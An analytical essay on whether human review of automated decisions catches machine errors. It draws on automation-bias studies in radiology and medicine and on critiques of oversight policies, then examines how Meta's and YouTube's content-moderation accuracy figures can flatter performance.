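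If the dignity argument succeeds, a person must be involved before the decision, because no later review can give the dead the consideration they were owed. The argument also requires that person to do more than sign off. Asaro wants them to have training, good information, enough time to deliberate and responsibility for the result. Someone who must rapidly approve a stream of targets may be no better than an automaton.

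### Judgement on one's own case

A bank's model may correctly predict that 80% of applicants with a certain record will repay their loans, but an applicant may still want the bank to judge her as an individual. Aristotle thought that general rules cannot deal rightly with some matters of human conduct, and German lawyers call justice in the particular case *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) argues that predictive algorithms in court are incompatible with the law's commitment to such justice because they rely on patterns in whole populations. More data would only partly solve this problem. A model that uses 500 facts about each person sorts people into smaller groups than one that uses five, but it still treats two people with the same 500 facts alike, even if they differ in a way the data doesn't capture.

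People generalise too, however. A judge who jails a defendant because of three missed court dates is relying on how such defendants tend to behave. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) concludes that arguments from individual judgement, accuracy, participation and reason-giving, and wider effects on society do not justify a general right to a human decision, although European data protection law contains a version of one. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A model is usually called well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so that about 20% of the borrowers it rates as a 20% risk default.

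A preference for human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq recounts that Flint, Michigan, abandoned a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 under community pressure. The city went back to human choices, which had a far lower hit rate.

Calibration describes a group, though, so it doesn't help an applicant who says she differs from the rest of her group. A person can add a fact that the model has no input for, like the broken leg in Meehl's cinema example. Experts who look for such exceptions on their own find too many, but the applicant usually knows whether she has one. If she can ask for a review, the bank's staff will spend more time on cases where they can learn something that isn't in the model's data. Some applicants will claim exceptions they don't have, so the staff must still check. The review can come after the decision, as long as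 the bank can still change it.

### The right to contest a decision

Contestability means that people can find out why a decision went against them, dispute it, and reach someone with the power to change it. Asaro sees this as the core of due process, which gives people the right to question a rule, or how officials applied it, before a human who can understand the objection. Asaro also claims that most attempts to automate administrative justice have made it much worse, citing 2008 work by the legal scholar Danielle Citron. Newer systems may do better, but people would still have the right to object.

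*Binary Governance*, a law article on European data protection, distinguishes three concerns behind calls to regulate algorithmic decisions. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias, which audits, technical requirements and oversight boards can address. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate, and dignitary concerns are about respect for a person's dignity and autonomy. The article argues that only individual rights can fully address the last two. An accuracy figure is mainly relevant to instrumental concerns. Even if a lender's model predicted defaults well from postcodes, an applicant could still object that her postcode is not a proper reason to refuse her a loan.

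Even if a decision needs a person, that person may not need to review it before it takes effect. Huq argues that claims to a human decision are about when people take part, since people also design and build the machine. An appeal gives the individual a hearing at a fraction of the cost of reviewing every decision. Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and 2,000 people appeal. The agency pays for 2,000 reviews instead of 100,000. But if only 100 of the 500 people with wrong decisions appeal, at least 400 errors stand.

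Some people never learn that they have something to appeal, or cannot show what went wrong. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Claimants who missed the questionnaires from Michigan's MIDAS system were in a similar position. An appeal can replace prior review only if people hear of the decision in time, understand the grounds for it and do not suffer lasting harm while they wait. Michigan could have met the last condition by taking no money until a person had heard the claimant's side.

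Appeals also miss errors that seem to favour the person concerned. A patient whose prescription the AI wrongly renews has no reason to complain, and may discover the error only when the drug does harm. Someone else has to look for such mistakes. Auditing a sample of renewals can show roughly how common they are, but if the harm is quick and permanent, the audit comes too late for the patient, so the prescription has to be checked before it is renewed.

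## Whether human review catches the machine's mistakes

Checking a prescription before it is renewed protects the patient only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. Some critics of automated decisions think reviewers seldom do. They think case-by-case review falsely reassures officials and the public, who stop worrying once they hear that a person has the final say.

### Policies that rely on reviewers

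Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should review (Green's term is "oversee") the algorithms that governments use. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that staff may overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

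Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can get around a rule against "solely" automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Staff with real discretion tend to overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases. None of the documents defines "meaningful", though they suggest that reviewers should understand the system, be free to disagree with it and weigh other information. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are grounds to doubt it.

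In the field, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but mostly to jail defendants whose scores favored release, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The extra jailing may only reflect caution, but the racial disparity is much harder to defend. However, Green mentions a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes.

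Green thinks human review is inherently difficult because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. That is a good reason to expect trouble, but staff who are less accurate overall can still catch the algorithm's errors if they make mistakes on different cases or have information it lacks.

Ineffective review can also protect a bad system from criticism. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to explain in writing why the use is acceptable at all, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the plan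 relies on reviewers, the agency would also need experiments showing that the reviewers can do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan.

Green would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. This is close to the argument that accurate algorithms don't need human oversight, but the agency would have to show much more than an accuracy figure.

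### Reviewers who take the blame

Reviewers who cannot prevent a failure may still be blamed for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the technology fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving two junior pilots in control who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water four minutes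 and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was switched off while the software was driving.

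A handful of well-known accidents show that putting a person formally in charge may determine who gets blamed without making anyone safer. They cannot establish how often the wrong person gets blamed. Elish doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that operators always take the blame. The press blamed the computer when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s.

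### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences in standard deviations to allow comparison between tasks scored in different ways. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

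People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. When the AI was the better performer, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54, and when the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is how most human review works.

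Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. In each, the AI was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, review works worst once the machine is more accurate than its reviewers, which is also when organisations most want to drop it.

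The evidence for an average loss is weaker than it looks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022–23. Using the better of two noisy scores as the baseline also inflates that baseline a little. But the team behind the meta-analysis has since repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In the October 2026 results, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and the automated pipeline may have made errors that small checks missed. Even so, two almost entirely separate sets of studies have now found effects in the same direction.

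Averages across so many tasks are a poor guide to any one profession. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists, most of them paid, read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists read cases with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

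Seeing the AI's predictions didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, although they moved their estimates towards the AI's. They improved when the AI predicted a very low probability of disease and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent evidence, although both judgments were based on the same X-ray. The AI was a 2019 model, so a current one would probably outperform more of the radiologists, but a better model doesn't correct either mistake.

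This experiment measured overall performance, not how people respond to a known error. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI. After ten scans with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which had wrong ones. The last column below combines the results for correct and wrong suggestions in those proportions.

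| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced radiologists did better, though only slightly. They still missed more than half of the machine's errors and gave a wrong grade in about 18% of the cases where its suggestion was right. By the break-even formula, review at those rates would reduce errors only if the machine was wrong more than 28% of the time. These figures overstate the harm, however, because a wrong grade can be a small disagreement that would not change a patient's care. They also don't show how the radiologists would have done without help, because they compare only right suggestions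 with wrong ones.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, compares how nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without an AI. Among scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23% when they saw the alarm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each of these percentages comes from just 30 readings, but experience mattered in both studies.

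### Language models and doctors

Language models give doctors whole diagnoses and arguments, not just a score, which might make their mistakes easier to spot. The best-known trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes 50 physicians working through up to six written cases in an hour, half of them with access to the model. Physicians with access scored 76% and those using only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

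Besides failing to use good advice, as in that trial, doctors also fail to reject bad advice. Sánchez describes another trial in which physicians trained in how AI works were still misled when the model was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely, but wrong advice made them less accurate than people working without help.

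Some evidence is more encouraging. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later randomised trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks found a modest improvement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed a mistake.

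### What changes the catch rate

Reviewers need enough time to form a view. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment took about 2.8 minutes per patient, and seeing the AI's prediction made them slightly slower. At that pace, one person can check 150 cases in seven hours. An organisation that assigns the same person 1,000 cases in those hours allows about 25 seconds for each, not much more than the 20 seconds intelligence officers have described spending on some military targets. But time alone is not enough. The physicians with GPT-4 spent more than eight minutes on each case and still gained almost nothing from using it.

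*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine as its answers become harder to verify. This may help explain why AI has worked well in colonoscopy, where the software marks a possible growth on the screen and the doctor can look at it straight away. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with such software, compared with 40.4% without it.

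Laboratory experiments probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch, because errors are so common in them. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of scans in which half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Someone who checks 150 cases a day from a machine with a 0.5% error rate will see less than one error a day on average, and people are especially likely to miss rare targets. An organisation can counter this by planting known errors among the real cases. The objection that reviewers try less hard in a laboratory is less convincing, at least for the chest X-ray study. Its radiologists did about as well as the hospital doctors who had first read the same scans, and bonuses for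 accuracy made no significant difference.

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's can help, according to experiments that Green cites. It also takes more work, since the reviewer does the whole job each time. Even then, reviewers may still defer to the machine. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists graded mammograms and then saw an AI's output. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

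A reviewer can add something when they have information the machine lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, the clinical history brought radiologists 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, while the AI's predictions brought no significant gain. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation. The earlier meta-analysis had just three experiments of this kind, too few to establish whether dividing the task improves results.

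Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the machine. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override, which may stop careless overrides but makes agreement the easier choice. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests that people resist automation bias better when they feel accountable for their decisions. Holding reviewers accountable seems fair only if they also have the time, information and authority to overrule the machine. Otherwise they become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

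Counting overrides is a poor way to tell whether reviewers feel free to disagree with the machine. Under some of the guidance in Green's survey, very frequent agreement counts as a sign that the process is really automated. But if a machine is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 199 times out of 200, and so would a reviewer who approved 199 cases without looking and happened to reject one.

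Finally, reviewers may lose their skill over time. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies without AI before and after they began using it routinely. The share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, an organisation that measures its reviewers' catch rate once, soon after introducing the system, will overestimate how many mistakes they catch a few years later.

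### Remove it, repair it or don't deploy

Suppose a benefits agency's system gets 10% of claims wrong, and a test shows that reviewers catch a fifth of those errors and overturn no correct decisions. Review then cuts the error rate from 10% to 8%. The low catch rate reflects the reviewers' performance and is no evidence that the machine is good enough to work alone, so people may agree that the review is weak and still disagree about what to do.

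Removing review makes sense if the agency could accept a 10% error rate with nobody checking, and if the reviewers serve no other important purpose. The case is stronger when reviewers make the decisions worse, as people did with the fake hotel reviews. The agency could then spend the money it saves on appeals or audits.

Fixing the review process makes sense when people have something to contribute and the process wastes it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide its X-rays between radiologists and the AI, based on how the radiologists in their study behaved. If missing a disease costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs much more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's answer. A hospital that followed this advice would employ fewer reviewers but rely more on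 their judgement.

The remaining choice is not to use the system, which follows if it was acceptable only because someone was supposed to catch its errors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, despite concerns about its errors and bias, partly because judges could overrule it. Green argues that if the court would not have allowed the score without that safeguard, there is little evidence for allowing it with the safeguard. The benefits agency would be in the same position if it had promised that caseworkers would catch the mistakes. After learning that they miss four out of five, it would have to show that a 10% error rate was acceptable from the start before it could drop the caseworkers and keep the system.

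## What a reported accuracy figure counts in content moderation

Meta is handing much of its content moderation to AI, saying the AI now makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Meta also publishes several measures of its errors, so outsiders can work out what each figure counts and leaves out.

### From reviewers to language models

For years, Meta used software to detect suspicious posts and human reviewers, often employed by contractors such as Accenture, to judge them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that in January 2025 Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes". Meta therefore narrowed the scanning to serious matters such as terrorism, child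 exploitation and fraud. It was also using large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, to take posts out of the reviewers' queue when the models classified them with high confidence as breaking no rule.

When Meta announced its wider shift to AI in March 2026, it had promising results from early tests. One system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while the old ones handled about 80 languages.

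In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, and that Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (summarised in heise online, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, 2026). Insiders said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said that in tests since March, LLMs had on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

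According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, one employee told the newspaper that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Staff also complained that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which the company disputed.

The Guardian published similar complaints on 25 November. Employees described "skeleton teams" after some groups were cut by half or two-thirds, and said the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English (bdnews24.com, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). One employee said it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could fix a mistake (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Meta denied any political bias, repeated the 13% and 10% figures, and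 pointed out that users can appeal.

The staff accounts are anonymous, and people whose teams are shrinking may be inclined to see the worst. Their accounts can reveal kinds of error that Meta's averages don't show, but not how common those errors are. A count by Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, has the same limitation. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, but it can count only the cases it hears about. Its figures also don't show how many of the takedowns were wrong or whether AI decided them.

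Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) still leaves people to write policies, train and test models, and make the most consequential decisions, including those about police reports and appeals against disabled accounts. Users can also appeal when Meta removes a post, but the company's list of human tasks does not guarantee that a person will decide those appeals.

TikTok is making similar cuts. In July 2026 it revealed plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in the department that enforces its rules, as it adopts "the latest technological innovations", according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter. It had already cut its moderation team in Singapore several times. When TikTok put British moderation jobs at risk in 2025, it said that automation took down more than 85% of the videos it removed for breaking its rules. That figure doesn't measure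 how accurate the automated decisions were.

### Five percentages for the same posts

Suppose users publish 100,000 posts on a platform in one day, and 1,500 of them break the rules. The platform removes 1,000 posts, 900 of them rightly and 100 wrongly. It removes 950 of the 1,000 before any user reports them. All the percentages in the table describe that day.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
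|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals as a share of all posts | 100 ÷ 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Accuracy | (900 + 98,400) ÷ 100,000 | 99.3% |
| Proactive rate (removals made before a user report) | 950 ÷ 1,000 | 95% |
| Precision | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 900 ÷ 1,500 | 60% |

The platform could truthfully say that it wrongly removes only one post in a thousand. A user whose post was just removed would care more that one removal in ten is wrong, and a user worried about scams would care more that 40% of violations stay up. Dividing by all posts makes almost any number of wrong removals look small. A platform that chose its 1,000 removals at random would get about 985 of them wrong, and could still say that it wrongly removed less than 1% of posts.

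According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed less than 1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. The same page gives a less flattering but more useful figure, precision, which is the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives Meta's count of wrong removals that quarter as at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than half a million a day combined.

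Precision has since reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026. The rise on Instagram is some of the best published evidence that moderation improved while LLMs were taking it over, but it is not conclusive. Facebook's figure barely moved, and neither figure separates the LLMs' decisions from those of people and older software.

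Meta sensibly estimates precision by having people recheck a sample of removed posts and label each one as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post and a third settles any disagreement, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains. The sample excludes violations that stayed up, so a platform could raise its precision by removing only the most blatant violations. Similarly, if an LLM wrongly clears a post, such as a threat, and takes it out of the review queue, the precision figure doesn't include that mistake.

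An overall precision figure also mixes different kinds of decisions. Meta removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam from Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose Meta is right in 92% of 300 million spam removals but only 60% of 9 million removals for violence and incitement. Its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta recognises this problem and estimates precision separately for each type of harm when it counts wrong removals, but its headline figure combines them.

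The number of wrong removals depends on how much a platform removes as well as how well it judges. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States after the January policy change. Over the same period, it cut worldwide spam removals on Facebook from 730 million a quarter to 366 million, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. If the share of wrong removals had stayed the same, that cut alone would have halved the number of posts wrongly removed as spam. Users benefit when fewer posts are wrongly removed, but a platform can achieve this without judging posts any better.

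Quarterly averages can hide a bad few days. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that in late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for "a very brief period". Meta did not say how long, but if it was three days, the bug would have added only about 3% to the quarter's total. At the previous quarter's pace, that would still mean more than 1.5 million extra wrong removals. A careless reviewer affects only the posts they handle, whereas faulty software can affect every post it handles until someone notices. Someone did notice this bug, which counts in favour of Meta's monitoring.

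### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

Meta's claim that LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than people doesn't include either error rate. If reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, the models get 8.7% wrong, and switching to them would prevent 13,000 mistakes per million decisions. If reviewers get 1% wrong, the models get 0.87% wrong, and switching would prevent 1,300.

The models reportedly also find 10% more violations, but the two improvements together could raise precision only slightly. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them rightly and 10 wrongly. A model that finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer wrong removals would remove 99 posts rightly and about 9 wrongly. Precision would rise from 90% to 92%. That gain is useful, especially across millions of posts, but it is probably smaller than someone who hears the two percentages would expect. The example assumes that "mistakes"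 means wrong removals. If Meta counts missed violations as mistakes too, the two claims partly describe the same improvement.

An average improvement can leave some users worse off. The table gives invented numbers for a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes overall.

| Language of the post | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 570 | −29% |
| All others | 200 | 300 | +50% |
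| Total | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

Meta's staff describe weaknesses in some languages, while the company says the models apply its rules more accurately and consistently across languages. Separate error rates for each language would largely settle the disagreement. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show how serious the mistakes are, since a model could make fewer mistakes about spam and more about threats. Meta's tests suggest large differences between types of content. Mistakes about adult solicitation fell by more than 60%, so if the tests are comparable, the models must have reduced mistakes by less than 13% in some other areas, or made more mistakes than people there.

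The comparison also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. Meta says that before it deploys a model, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a demanding test if the experienced reviewers are right. But heise online reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. A model that has learned the reviewers' bad habits may then score well because the experienced reviewers share them.

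Publishing the tests would let outsiders check all this. In March the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked the company to do so and to show how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the possible benefits, including less exposure of reviewers to horrific material, but wanted independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating. The Board has since had early, confidential access to the LLM system and is preparing guidance for the whole industry, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board's findings may be better informed than anyone else's outside Meta, but readers will not be able to check them against the confidential material.

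### Why a high proactive rate can hide missed violations

Platforms often report how much harmful content they remove before anyone complains. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this measure as the number of items the company found and acted on before a user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. In the example with 100,000 posts, the platform missed 600 violations and had a proactive rate of 95%. The rate would have been the same if it had missed 6,000, because the fraction leaves out posts that nobody acts on. A platform that ignored every user report would score 100%, since it would act only on items it had found before users reported them.

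Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reported a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech but acknowledged that this "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta still publishes similar figures. It says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but these figures don't include the scam ads that stayed up.

Meta's proactive rate is the share of removed posts that Meta acted on before a user reported them. Thousands of people may have seen a post by then, so RMIT misreads the rate when it writes that Meta caught 97% of the violent and graphic posts it removed in one quarter "before reaching users". Policy changes can also move the rate when detection is no better or worse. Since January 2025, Meta has waited for user reports before acting on many less serious violations, which should lower the rate for those rules.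 Meta also used to count a removal as proactive if its software noticed the post first, even if a user then reported it before Meta acted. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that such cases now count as reactive, though the change made little difference.

### Prevalence depends on who labels the sample

Meta considers prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, its most important measure. Because prevalence counts views rather than posts, a post seen a million times counts far more than one seen twice. Meta estimates it from a labelled sample of what users see. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) recommends this approach because, unlike the proactive rate, it can reveal content that nobody detected or reported.

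The result still depends on the labels. At the end of 2025, measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to a change in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples, which led them to judge similar content differently, and did not think users were seeing more nudity. The new labels may well be more accurate, in which case the earlier figures were too low.

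In the first half of 2026, measured prevalence of the same material on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the fall to LLMs that had closed gaps in its enforcement. This explanation is plausible, but the fall is about as large as the rise that retraining had caused on Instagram. Attributing the fall to better enforcement would require knowing that the labelling had stayed the same.

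The rules can also change. After Meta relaxed its policies in January 2025, some posts that used to count as hate speech no longer did. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, argues that the company's figures for the following quarter therefore probably don't reflect what happened on its platforms. Prevalence can fall because harmful posts disappear or because the company stops calling them violations. For some harms there is no comparable figure. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it could not measure the prevalence of misinformation as it does for bullying.

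### When AI labels the sample

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. It has good reasons to, since violations are rare and labelling is expensive. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains only about 10 violations. To estimate prevalence to within 0.01 percentage points by simple random sampling, a company would need people to label nearly 400,000 views every quarter, in dozens of languages.

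The AI that moderates content and the AI that measures prevalence may make the same mistakes. Suppose a sample of 10,000 views includes 20 violations that the moderating model missed, 10 of which use drug slang that neither model recognizes. The measuring model labels those 10 as harmless, and the platform reports a prevalence of 0.1% when the true figure is 0.2%. If dealers then switch to the slang because it works, true prevalence could rise while the reported figure stays flat. Using AI to check removals would raise a similar problem, since a model that misclassified satire as hatred the first time might well do so again.

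Human reviewers share blind spots too, and those trained from the same manual can all misunderstand the same joke. The change on Instagram also shows how much human labels can shift. An AI that labels every sample the same way could make comparisons over time more reliable, as long as the company doesn't change the model. If it does, an apparent trend may again come from the labelling. Models can change quickly. Meta, for example, has reportedly moved its moderation from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

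Pinterest already relies on AI labels, with several safeguards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses machine learning to help choose the sample and an LLM to label it. Before the model goes into use, its decisions must reach a minimum quality compared with human review, according to a Pinterest engineering post. Afterwards, people check selected samples for possible blind spots in the AI, and the company periodically tests the model on sets labelled by its policy experts. It also records which model, instructions and policy version produced each label.

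These checks require far less human labour than labelling everything, but they work only if the human labels are independent. Experts who see the AI's answer first may just agree with it, as the radiologists who read mammograms often did. The experts also need a steady supply of new posts, including ones that the AI confidently called harmless, because an old test set won't contain new slang. A platform that cuts its reviewers therefore still needs some skilled people to measure how accurate its moderation is.

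### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube to send many of its reviewers home, leaving far fewer people to check videos. Until then, software had flagged suspicious videos and people had usually decided whether to remove them. YouTube now let the software remove more videos on its own. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted more mistaken removals because it thought leaving harmful videos up would be worse. Its transparency figures for the quarters before and after the change are below.

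| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

From the second quarter alone, YouTube could have reported that it had reversed only 1.4% of its removals, or that half of the people who appealed had been right. The true error rate was probably above 1.4%, since some users with good cases never appeal, and below 50%, since fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal and the users who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not. Both percentages doubled, though, which strongly suggests that the software was making more mistakes than the earlier combination of software and people.

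The appeals worked partly because YouTube had assigned extra staff to them. By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back to ordinary moderation. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not match people's nuanced judgement about which videos to remove.

YouTube's software in 2020 was much cruder than today's LLMs, so its error rate is a poor guide to Meta's. The speed of YouTube's reversal may be more relevant. YouTube could reverse its decision within six months because it had sent its reviewers home without dismissing them. A platform that has ended its contracts with moderation firms would first have to find and train new reviewers.

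## Base rates and unequal costs in military targeting

YouTube could put 161,000 removed videos back online in a single quarter, but an army can't reverse a strike on the wrong person, so it has reason to tolerate far fewer errors. It also has to find a few fighters among many more civilians, which makes false alarms hard to avoid.

### Lavender

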